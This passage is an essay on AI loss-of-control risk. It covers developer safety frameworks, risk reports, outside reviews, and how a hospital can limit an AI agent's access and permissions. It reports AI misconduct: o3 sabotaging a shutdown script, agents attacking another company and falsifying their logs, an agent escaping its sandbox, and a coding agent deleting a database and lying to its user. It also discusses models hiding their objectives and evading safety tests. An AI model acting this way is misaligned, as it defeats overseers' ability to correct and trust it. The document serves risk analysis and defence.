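Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework of this kind, in September 2023. In February 2026 it announced a third version, intended to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent (Anthropic, 2026). *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026) took effect on 8 July. It provides for a roadmap of safety work, regular risk reports and external reviews, and an appendix sets out commitments about competitors.

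*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces complaints from Nathan Calvin, who investigates AI companies on behalf of AI safety. Calvin says the rewrite also abandoned Anthropic's promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risk. He also objects that Anthropic wrote a second, weaker framework for legal compliance that has no binding rules on the models the company uses internally.

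Amodei defends both changes as necessary for flexibility. He calls his company's strategy a "race to the top", in which a developer shows that it can build AI responsibly and so raises standards across the industry. He thinks this works far better if the developer is at the frontier. He also lists costly things Anthropic has done for safety, including its support for California's SB 53 and strict safeguards against biological weapons. These are evidence that the company will give up money for safety. But the argument for staying at the frontier would apply at any level of danger, as long as competitors kept going.

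*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, takes a middle position. It argues that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow, and it welcomes the risk reports and roadmap, though both still rely largely on self-reporting. It also raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

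GovAI is right that a promise nobody will keep gives false comfort. But outsiders could also have cited the old promise if Anthropic had broken it. A company that promises only to publish its reasoning can keep that promise while training a model it considers dangerous.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's approach still centres on its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which concentrates on three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Loss of control is not one of the three, although self-improvement could contribute to it. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the attention to misaligned models used inside the company, which an earlier version barely mentioned. But it says the sections on safeguards do not specify how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works, and concludes that the framework is not much of a commitment.

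The 2025 version also loosened a limit on releases. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk. It now said it would consider releasing a "high" risk model with suitable precautions, and even a "critical" risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. A second release might add little danger if the first model was already available to everyone. The exception is harder to defend for loss of control, because each additional model that might escape raises the chance that one will.

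In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices match the new legal requirements. It lists loss of control as one of four areas with their own risk tiers. The EU's code requires developers to assess the same four areas, so OpenAI seems to have listed loss of control because of the law. The document also covers how the company investigates and reports critical safety incidents. OpenAI (2026) says the older framework remains the foundation and includes internal practices that go beyond the law.

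The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) adds that the work went to existing teams and that the company called this streamlining before a stock-market listing. OpenAI denied the report on 18 August. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) reports the company's claim that the team still exists and has strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement. OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, had recently left.

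The two accounts may differ mostly over what counts as a team. Specialists in each area can do good work without a central group, but each may miss a danger that spans several areas, as with the July agents, which combined hacking skill with a habit of ignoring instructions. In its denial, OpenAI didn't say whether it still has someone with the authority to stop a test, which matters more than what it calls the group.

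### Anthropic's argument that the risk was low

Anthropic published its second risk report in August 2026, covering February to July. The company raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks the argument for that rating into separate claims. "Pervasive" misalignment affects a model's behaviour in all situations, while "context-dependent" misalignment appears only in certain ones.

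| Subject | Anthropic's claim |
|---|---|
| Strong abilities to act covertly | Models are unlikely to have them |
| Misalignment that Anthropic knows about | Expected harm is low |
| Severe pervasive misalignment that nobody has found | Very unlikely |
| Severe context-dependent misalignment that nobody has found | Expected harm is low |
| Safeguards against catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely to work |
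| Safeguards against catastrophe from undetected pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely to work |

Breaking the case up like this lets a critic say exactly which claim is weak. In the last row, Anthropic says it is only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if a model were severely misaligned in everything it did and nobody had noticed. The rating therefore depends heavily on such misalignment being very unlikely and on models being poor at covert action.

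Anthropic gives four reasons to think that undetected pervasive misalignment is very unlikely: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the way it trained these particular models, and its tests of their alignment. It says that each reason alone makes the problem only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

Four modest reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent. If someone starts with even odds that a model is severely misaligned, and each reason cuts the odds by a factor of three, together they cut the odds by a factor of 81, which leaves a chance of about 1.2%. If all four depended on the same evidence, they would cut the odds only once, leaving 25%. Anthropic's reasons are probably somewhere in between. Its good experience with earlier models, for example, depends partly on having tested those models for misalignment.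 Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often, and have stronger covert abilities, than it believes.

### METR's review

On 20 October METR published an outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk had been low in July, as Anthropic had concluded. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Because of examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

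The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, so they could judge the argument but could do little to check the facts behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage but did neither, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

METR had criticised Anthropic's reasoning before. Anthropic's first risk report, published in February, argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from the company's models automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

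Other developers have also allowed some outside scrutiny. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic took part in METR's pilot study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It assessed "rogue deployment", in which AI agents run inside a company without its permission or oversight. Agents used internally deserve this attention because they can work on the developer's own code and on training later models.

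### Why limited ability is a temporary reason

A model that can't carry out a catastrophe is safe whatever its goals are. A model's limited capabilities are therefore a good reason not to worry about it, but that reason no longer holds once the developer builds a more capable model.

Invented numbers show how quickly this can happen. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has severe misalignment nobody has found, a 1% chance that such a model would be able to cause a catastrophe, and a 40% chance that the safeguards would then fail. The overall risk is

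0.05 × 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.0002

or one in 5,000. Now suppose the chance that its successor would be able to cause a catastrophe is 50%, and nothing else changes. The risk rises to 1%, fifty times as much, although the developer has become no more careless. To get back to one in 5,000, it would have to cut the chance of undetected misalignment tenfold, to 0.5%, and the failure rate of its safeguards fivefold, to 8%. Those are the two parts of Anthropic's case to which METR gave less credit.

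The developer also has to notice when the risk changes. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, and it is less confident in its low rating for that risk. On 5 November 2026, METR published a second review, based on much wider access, titled *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

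An early warning should leave time to prepare. METR published this finding more than three months after the models it concerned, and by then Anthropic had revised its threshold for automated research. Developers may have good reasons to revise a threshold as they learn more about a danger, but the companies closest to a threshold also have the strongest motive to change it.

### What Anthropic told investors

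In October 2026 Anthropic published the S-1 prospectus for its planned sale of shares. Nolan reports that about 94 of its roughly 300 pages deal with risks to the business. Besides the usual warnings about competition, regulation and the economy, Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledges that people within the company share this concern.

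One more specific warning is that misaligned or self-preserving systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Another concerns Anthropic's own work. Claude writes a large and growing share of the company's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned Claude could undermine that work or put weaknesses into the training of future models. The models have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, so Anthropic may become less able to measure their alignment.

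A prospectus lists the ways buyers could lose money, so it can cover harm to humanity only as harm to the company. For example, Anthropic warns that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover the damage from a catastrophic AI incident. Insurers pool many losses that are unlikely to happen together, but one flawed model could fail for thousands of customers on the same day.

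Anthropic's shareholders, like the owners of the payments company in the earlier example, can lose no more than their company is worth. So they have a reason to care whether a catastrophe happens, but much less reason to care how large it is.

The filing may show that Anthropic is unusually candid. Few companies would tell potential shareholders that their product could threaten humanity, and Anthropic's leaders and staff had given the same warning for years. Or the filing may be legal self-protection. Investors can sue over a prospectus that leaves out an important risk, so lawyers have good reason to list every danger they can think of. A company can list a danger without saying how likely it is or committing to reduce it.

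Both readings can be true, and neither settles whether the danger is real. The phrase about existential risk is the least informative part, since Anthropic was already known for saying this and had little to lose by repeating it. Anthropic's admission that it may get worse at measuring its models' alignment is more informative, because it could worry a customer today and undermines the reassurance in the company's own risk report.

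Anthropic has also described the problem differently to Congress. Calvin's list includes a letter about incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders, which the company called "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic later backed away from the letter, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. A company can be sued for telling investors too little about a danger, but it can face regulation if it alarms legislators. Anyone who relies on a developer's description of a risk should check who it was written for.

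### A shared limit on capability

Both leading developers have tied some of their commitments to what rivals do, Anthropic in its appendix on competitors and OpenAI in an exception it allowed itself in 2025. A developer that slows down alone gives its competitors time to catch up. OpenAI says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped its sandbox, and that this came "at a real competitive cost".

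An agreement that binds everyone would remove this difficulty. On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed one. They would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Under their proposal, developers would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one.

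They chose perplexity as the yardstick, as Pachocki had suggested a week earlier, and called it their "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures how unsure a model is about the next fragment of a text after pretraining, and the loss discussed earlier is its logarithm. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's loss of 0.99 means that the model was about as unsure as someone choosing between 2.7 equally likely fragments. For a later model, with a loss of 0.76, the figure is 2.1. The two models' scores are therefore close together, so a limit would have to be set very precisely.

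Perplexity is appealing because a developer can measure it before training the model to act as an agent. Under Pachocki's plan, developers would not cross the first limit until their ability to monitor what AI systems do had reached a concrete milestone. But Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

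### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) summarises his objections. Each developer measures perplexity on its own private code, so nobody can compare the scores. Repetitive code is easier to predict than varied code, so the same model might score 0.75 at one company and 0.85 at another. Under a limit of 0.80, only the first company would have to stop. The limit would also give developers a motive to choose difficult test material, which makes a model look weaker than it is.

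An independent body could solve much of this by keeping one secret set of test material and scoring every company's models on it. It would need access to unreleased models and would have to keep the material out of all training data.

Kaplan's other objection, which is harder to meet, is that developers that reached a limit on perplexity could go on making their models more capable through reinforcement learning, which he warns "may be a more dangerous path". Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, about 0.904, so the limit would have treated them as equals. But they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability, a difference that arose after pretraining. The July incident gives his warning some support, because reinforcement learning rewards models for high scores, and OpenAI's agents attacked another company to get one.

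Defenders of the proposal could add a second limit that covers reinforcement learning. They would need another measure for it, and an index that Anthropic calculates privately has the same weakness as a loss that OpenAI calculates privately. Kaplan is also judging a competitor's proposal, which could favour OpenAI if OpenAI's strengths lie elsewhere. His comparison of the two models is still a good argument, whatever his motives. Altman and Brockman's principle of requiring safeguards before each step doesn't depend on perplexity.

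### When developers judge their own risk

The company that trained a model knows it best, but it also profits when the model is judged safe. It chooses the tests, sets the thresholds, decides what to publish and can revise its policy when a limit becomes inconvenient. Even honest staff may give their employer the benefit of the doubt on dozens of small judgements. Anthropic's risk report includes a review by Claude of the risk assessment. That review may well find mistakes, but if Claude were misaligned in a way nobody had noticed, the review would be worthless as evidence about its alignment.

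Kaplan favours outside evaluators who work inside the companies, and Anthropic has begun to try this. From 15 October 2026 it gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors, along with company hardware and office space. 日本時事新聞's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis. These terms are clearly better than those of the October review, but METR still needs Anthropic's permission and could lose its access if it became too unwelcome.

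Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk about verifying and auditing AI developers. Financial auditors check specific claims using accepted methods. AI companies seldom make standard, falsifiable claims about safety, and researchers have no agreed way to measure whether a system might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment test could mean that the model is aligned, or only that it learned in training to do well on such tests. Cotra therefore wants the evidence itself to be public, so that other researchers can debate what it means and develop standards.

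Companies have a legitimate reason to keep some evidence about the risk secret. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the pace of Anthropic's research, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. Publishing that information could therefore increase the risk. The details are also trade secrets, so Anthropic has a commercial reason to withhold them as well. But they would help outsiders judge how close AI is to improving itself. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about the risk, but readers have to take much of the evidence behind them on trust.

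## What organisations that use AI can do

A hospital, bank or ministry that uses an AI agent can decide how critical the agent's tasks are, what the agent can access and what it may do without approval. These choices also limit the damage from ordinary software faults. The organisation cannot stop anyone from building superintelligence or check a developer's evidence about misalignment.

### Criticality, access and permissions

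Stix and colleagues call these three levers deployment context, affordances and permissions. *Criticality* depends on both where the system is used and what it does there. For example, a military system that helps to aim weapons is high-stakes, but one that only transcribes old documents is not. In a high-stakes setting, a malfunction does severe harm, and people have little time to stop it from setting off other failures. *Access* is what the system can reach, such as email, files or the internet. *Permissions* determine what it may do there. For example, an agent might be allowed to read a social media site but not post on it.

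Suppose a hospital buys an AI agent to forecast demand, choose suppliers and place orders. The hospital keeps 30 days' worth of gloves but only three days' worth of dialysis fluid. Staff would have weeks to notice a mistake in a glove order, but a mistake in a dialysis fluid order could put patients in danger within days. The hospital therefore lets the agent order gloves by itself but requires a human buyer to approve every order for dialysis fluid.

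For each kind of access and each permission, the hospital then asks whether the task requires it and what else the agent could do with it. Both questions come from Stix and colleagues' checklist.

| What the vendor proposes | What else the agent could do | What the hospital allows |
|---|---|---|
| Reading patient records to forecast demand | Reveal patients' details to suppliers | Daily totals for each ward, without names |
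| Browsing the whole internet | Buy from fraudulent sites or probe other organisations' systems | A fixed list of suppliers' catalogues |
| Placing orders of any size | Spend the month's budget by mistake | Up to $5,000 an order and $40,000 a day |
| Cancelling orders | Stop a critical delivery | Asking a buyer to cancel |
| Changing suppliers' bank details | Send payments to a criminal | Nothing |

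Some of these compromises resemble those Stix and colleagues suggest for an email assistant. The assistant could see when its user is busy but not the details of appointments, and it could archive messages but not delete them.

The daily limit caps the loss without anyone having to estimate a probability. If the agent malfunctions and nobody notices for three days, it can spend at most $120,000. The limit on each order also makes human approval more useful. A buyer with seven hours to check all 400 of the day's orders would have about a minute for each, but about ten minutes if only 40 orders need approval.

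The hospital's ordering software has to enforce these limits, because an instruction to the agent may not be enough. OpenAI had trained its agent Operator to ask before doing anything irreversible, but Operator still made the unwanted purchase described earlier. The software should also add up orders to the same supplier, to stop the agent from getting around a limit by splitting a purchase, as the invented wholesaler's agent did.

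Stix and colleagues acknowledge that tighter limits make an agent less useful, and they expect competition to push organisations to loosen them. More capable systems might also persuade staff to grant wider access, or find a way around the restrictions. For a hospital, gradual loosening is the more immediate problem. A manager may have good reasons to raise the order limit during a busy winter and to add a new database in spring, without anyone considering what the agent can do with the two combined. The hospital should review the whole list whenever it widens one item or the vendor installs a new model.

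### Measures that pay off either way

Several precautions are worth having even if severe loss of control never happens, because they also help when a vendor goes bankrupt, a computer system fails or criminals attack.

First, organisations can keep staff who can do the work without AI. The hospital's buyers could order everything without the agent one day a month. Ordering would be slower on those 12 days a year, but the hospital would learn whether anyone still knows which supplier delivers at weekends or which brands of tubing fit its pumps. The invented bank described earlier lost this kind of knowledge when it cut its loan officers from 40 to two. The hospital could also raise its stock of dialysis fluid from three days to seven, which would help in a storm or a strike.

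The hospital also needs a way to stop the agent without the agent's cooperation. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report for the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 early trials so that it could continue its task. Clearer instructions made some models do this less often but did not eliminate it. The tests were contrived and the models are now old, but the precaution takes little effort. The hospital can cancel the agent's passwords from a system the agent cannot reach, and practise doing so twice a year.

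*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates containment, which halts an incident, from neutralising the threat. An organisation has to neutralise the threat before it lifts containment, or the same conditions will return. For the hospital, neutralising the threat means finding out why the agent failed, checking its pending orders and looking for other passwords it may have obtained before switching it back on. OpenAI skipped this step when it restarted its tests in July 2026.

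The hospital can switch to a second supplier of purchasing software if the first fails. But two products from different companies may run on the same model, so the hospital should ask which model each uses. A second contract takes money and staff time, and a small hospital may do better to rely on its purchasing staff as the backup.

Incident reporting should include near misses, such as when an agent tries to split an order and the software blocks it. One attempt may mean little to one hospital, but the vendor could recognise a pattern if 50 hospitals reported the same thing. Organisations must keep the logs where the agent cannot change them, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified some of their own records.

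Finally, a contract can require the vendor to disclose what it knows. The hospital could ask for:

- the name of the underlying model, and 30 days' notice before it changes
- the developer's published safety tests and any outside reviews
- notice within 24 hours of a serious safety incident involving the model
- the right to suspend the agent without a penalty.

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) already advises developers to tell users, and companies that build on their models, about known risks. A contract would make this an obligation. One hospital has little bargaining power over a large developer, and the vendor in between may not have much more. Hospitals that buy jointly have a better chance, and a ministry that pays for a hundred hospitals could make these terms a condition of purchase.

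### Measures that depend on the severe risk

Some other precautions are hard to justify unless severe loss of control is plausible. One is preparing for what governments might do to contain it. Gruetzemacher's proposals for the worst incidents include cutting off networks and, in the most extreme case, shutting down power. A hospital could face such a shutdown even if it had never used AI.

Suppose the hospital holds an extra 30 days of all its supplies. This would tie up $9 million, which at 5% interest costs $450,000 a year, before storage and expired stock. A few days' reserve pays for itself in ordinary emergencies, but a month's probably doesn't. The hospital can use the break-even method described earlier to work out how likely a long shutdown would have to be to justify the expense.

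Another such precaution is to keep agents out of the most critical tasks even after they have outperformed people in tests. If an agent would prevent two shortages of dialysis fluid a year, a hospital that refuses to use it exposes patients to those shortages. The hospital accepts these smaller failures, which it can already count, to protect patients from a severe failure that may never happen. It can reduce the harm by letting the agent forecast shortages while a human buyer places the orders.

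A ministry has more options than a single hospital. It could require hospitals to use several different models, so that one fault could not disrupt every hospital at once. This would mean higher prices and more training. Ordinary faults justify some of this diversity, but a ministry that paid for every region to manage without its main model would be paying mostly for protection against the severe case.

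### Warning signs and who acts on them

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues borrow a method that American intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to anticipate attacks. An *indicator* is something to watch for, and an *indication* is evidence that it is happening. They propose seven indicators for AI:

- scheming
- manipulation
- deception
- self-preservation
- unauthorised acquisition of resources
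- competent pursuit of the wrong goal
- gradual drift away from safe behaviour.

They combine these with warning levels from 0 to 5. Level 1 covers behaviour that researchers have seen only in laboratories and controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use. At level 4, either incidents are widespread, three or more indicators occur together, or there has been measurable harm. At level 5, people can no longer correct the system and there is large-scale harm.

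The levels are hard to apply. The coding system mentioned earlier, which deleted a company's database, also created over 4,000 fake user records and wrongly told its user that nobody could restore the data. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call this incident isolated, which suggests level 2, but they also find three indicators in it (deception, self-preservation and scheming), which suggests level 4. They do not say what level the world is at now, and their table does not specify who should act at each level. They also warn that dangerous systems may already be in wide use by level 4, so an organisation that waits for a general alarm could act too late.

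A hospital can avoid much of this difficulty by choosing signs it can observe itself and deciding in advance who will respond.

| Sign | Who acts | First action |
|---|---|---|
| The agent works around a limit | Buyer on duty | Suspend its right to place orders |
| The agent's account of an order doesn't match the ordering software's log | Head of purchasing | Stop the agent and check the past month's orders |
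| The agent tries to reach a system outside its list | Head of IT security | Cancel its passwords and look for others |
| The vendor changes the model or reports a serious incident | Head of IT security | Require approval for every order until tests are complete |
| An outside evaluator finds that an AI system has copied itself and avoided shutdown | Chief operating officer | Review every agent in a critical task within a week |

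The buyer on duty at night must be able to suspend the agent without asking anyone, and must not get into trouble for a false alarm. If a needless stop costs $2,000 in overtime, ten a year cost $20,000. That is a small price for avoiding a mistake like OpenAI's in June 2026, when staff let a test continue after an alert.

An organisation watching for these signs would still miss a system that behaved well until it could do serious damage. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies the system-safety method described earlier, which can reveal weaknesses before any sign appears. It examines the controller, the process it controls, the sensors that report what is happening, the equipment that carries out decisions and the delays between them. In the hospital, the stock count is a sensor. If the agent updates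 the count as well as placing the orders, the hospital could run out of dialysis fluid while the screen still showed a full storeroom. A weekly count by hand would fix this.

### Emergency response

Most proposals for responding to a severe incident are for governments and developers. Gruetzemacher lists two 2025 reports from the research organisation RAND, one on preparing organisations to work together and one on the institutions a response would require. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a study in 2026 of gaps in the UK government's arrangements.

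Gruetzemacher proposes a framework with different responses to accidental and adversarial loss of control. Accidental loss of control, for example when many agents interact too fast for people to supervise, calls for circuit breakers that people install in advance and can reset quickly. Adversarial loss of control, in which a system actively works against its overseers, calls for a planned series of increasingly drastic steps, because the system may adapt to each one.

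A hospital can install its own circuit breakers, such as the $40,000 daily limit, but only governments can order the more drastic steps. In a national emergency, the hospital would mostly need to keep treating patients while networks were down. Gruetzemacher argues that such resilience also makes containment more likely to succeed, because leaders will be more willing to order a shutdown if they expect the harm to be manageable. The argument is plausible, though no government has tested it. Containment also depends on someone recognising the emergency in time, and Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of the framework.

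The hospital's emergency plan can be short. It should cover who can disconnect the agents, how wards will order supplies by phone and on paper, and which authority and vendor to call. Much of this should already be in the hospital's cyberattack plan. The main addition is a list of every agent and the model each one uses, so that staff know which agents to disconnect when they receive a warning about a particular model.

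### What directors have to do

*Potential Enterprise Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Peregrine, 2026) argues that technology leaders' public remarks about AI going "rogue" should alert boards to risks in their own organisations. These remarks are weak evidence about how likely the danger is, but they make it harder for a director to claim later that nobody had raised it.

Courts judge directors more on how they oversee risks than on whether they predict them correctly. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, the Caremark decision of 1996 and later rulings require directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings central risks to the board, and to respond to the warnings it produces. In 2019 the state's highest court let a shareholder sue directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell, whose contaminated products had killed three people. The complaint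 alleged that the board had no regular process for monitoring food safety.

Shareholders seldom win such cases, because they have to show bad faith and not just poor judgement. Other countries have different rules, as do charities and public bodies, but a hospital board can still draw a practical lesson from the Delaware cases. If an AI agent orders supplies that keep patients alive, the board should know about it, ask how staff would stop the agent and record the answer. The board can do this without agreeing on the probability of superintelligence.

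### What insurers exclude

For years, ordinary business insurance policies covered many losses involving AI because they did not mention it. Lyons (2026) writes in *Arising Out of AI?* that this "silent AI" cover is ending. AI losses are hard to price, and one faulty model could cause thousands of them at once.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, whose standard forms most American general liability insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest one removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and certain other harms "arising out of" generative AI. Its definition of generative AI includes any trained system that can create content or responses, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. If the hospital's AI agent bought a chair that collapsed under a visitor, the insurer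 could argue that the injury arose out of AI, and the hospital could answer that the faulty chair caused it.

Insurance Journal (2026) reported that, as of July 2026, nobody knew how many insurers would use these forms. Insurers that exclude too much may lose customers, and some may prefer to cover AI for a higher premium. A co-author of the forms argued that without exclusions, some insurers might refuse to cover a business at all. But John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

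Directors should also check whether their own insurance excludes claims involving AI. The insurer Berkley has written an "absolute" AI exclusion for several products, including directors' and officers' insurance. The exclusion extends to breaches of legal duties concerning the use of AI. A director whose policy contained it could be uninsured against a lawsuit over failed oversight of an AI agent.

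Insurance against cyberattacks has changed less. According to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), most cyber insurers are clarifying how their policies apply to AI instead of excluding it. But these policies usually pay only after a security event, such as a break-in. If the hospital's agent used a password the hospital had given it to spend $120,000 on useless stock, the insurer might refuse to pay because there was no attacker and no unauthorised access. Some in the industry are also discussing exclusions for losses that a single model causes at many organisations at once, the kind of failure that would most resemble severe loss of control.

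A few insurers sell separate cover for faults in AI systems, and the law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that cyber or property policies may still cover lost business when an AI failure disrupts supplies. The hospital should describe two or three specific failures to its broker and ask, in writing, which policy would cover each one. No policy is likely to help much after a catastrophe, since Anthropic doubts that the whole industry could cover one.

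### The case for doing nothing specific

A hospital manager could object to most of this. The hospital's choices have almost no effect on whether anyone loses control of superintelligence. Infections and staff shortages harm patients today, and the board would have less time for them if it also had to discuss a hypothetical risk. The hospital already has plans for cyberattacks and power cuts, and a separate programme for loss of control might produce only paperwork and a false sense of safety.

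A hospital should not try to estimate when superintelligence will arrive, and it should put most of the useful precautions into its existing security and emergency plans. A clinic that uses AI only to draft letters, and has a person read each one, may need to do nothing more.

But the objection concerns the hospital's influence on the world, while the three levers concern its own exposure. Barrett, Newman and colleagues suggest that each organisation should take on the tasks for which it has much better information or abilities than others in the supply chain. The developer knows far more about the model, but only the hospital knows that it keeps three days' worth of dialysis fluid and that the agent updates the stock count.

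Existing plans can also miss problems specific to AI. Plans for cyberattacks are designed to detect an intruder, but an AI agent can do damage with access the hospital gave it. Plans for power cuts rely on other hospitals being able to help, but the same fault could affect every hospital that uses the same model. Adding these two cases to existing plans might take a few days, and a yearly review perhaps two hours, so the work is worthwhile even for people who think severe loss of control is very unlikely.

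### A sample risk register entry

Barrett, Newman and colleagues advise developers to track important risks even when nobody can measure them yet, and organisations that use AI can do the same. The hospital's entry leaves out the likelihood score and records what the hospital knows, who is responsible and what would prompt a review.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | Severe loss of control: AI systems, ours or other people's, cause grave harm, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible |
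| Recorded separately | Mistakes by our own agents that staff can contain, such as wrong orders |
| Likelihood | Unknown and not scored. Experts' estimates range from almost 0 to almost 100%, and no accepted method can settle the difference |
| How it could affect us | Failure of a model that we or our suppliers use; an attack by outside agents; an emergency shutdown of networks or power |
| Most serious effect | Dialysis fluid runs out after seven days |
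| Current safeguards | A buyer approves all critical orders; other orders have a $40,000 daily limit; staff order by hand one day a month; staff test the shutdown procedure twice a year |
| Known gaps | No second software supplier; unclear insurance cover; no plan for a network shutdown longer than a week |
| Owner | Chief operating officer, with the head of purchasing as deputy |
| Review at once if | A department wants an agent to handle a critical task without approval; an agent works around a limit; the vendor reports a serious safety incident; an evaluator finds that an AI system has copied itself and avoided shutdown |
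| Next review | 1 June 2027, if nothing prompts one earlier |

An entry without a score could disappear from a list that software sorts by score, so the chief operating officer should present it to the board once a year, whatever its position on the list. The board can then ask whether the hospital has closed any of the known gaps, which is easier to check than whether a probability was right.
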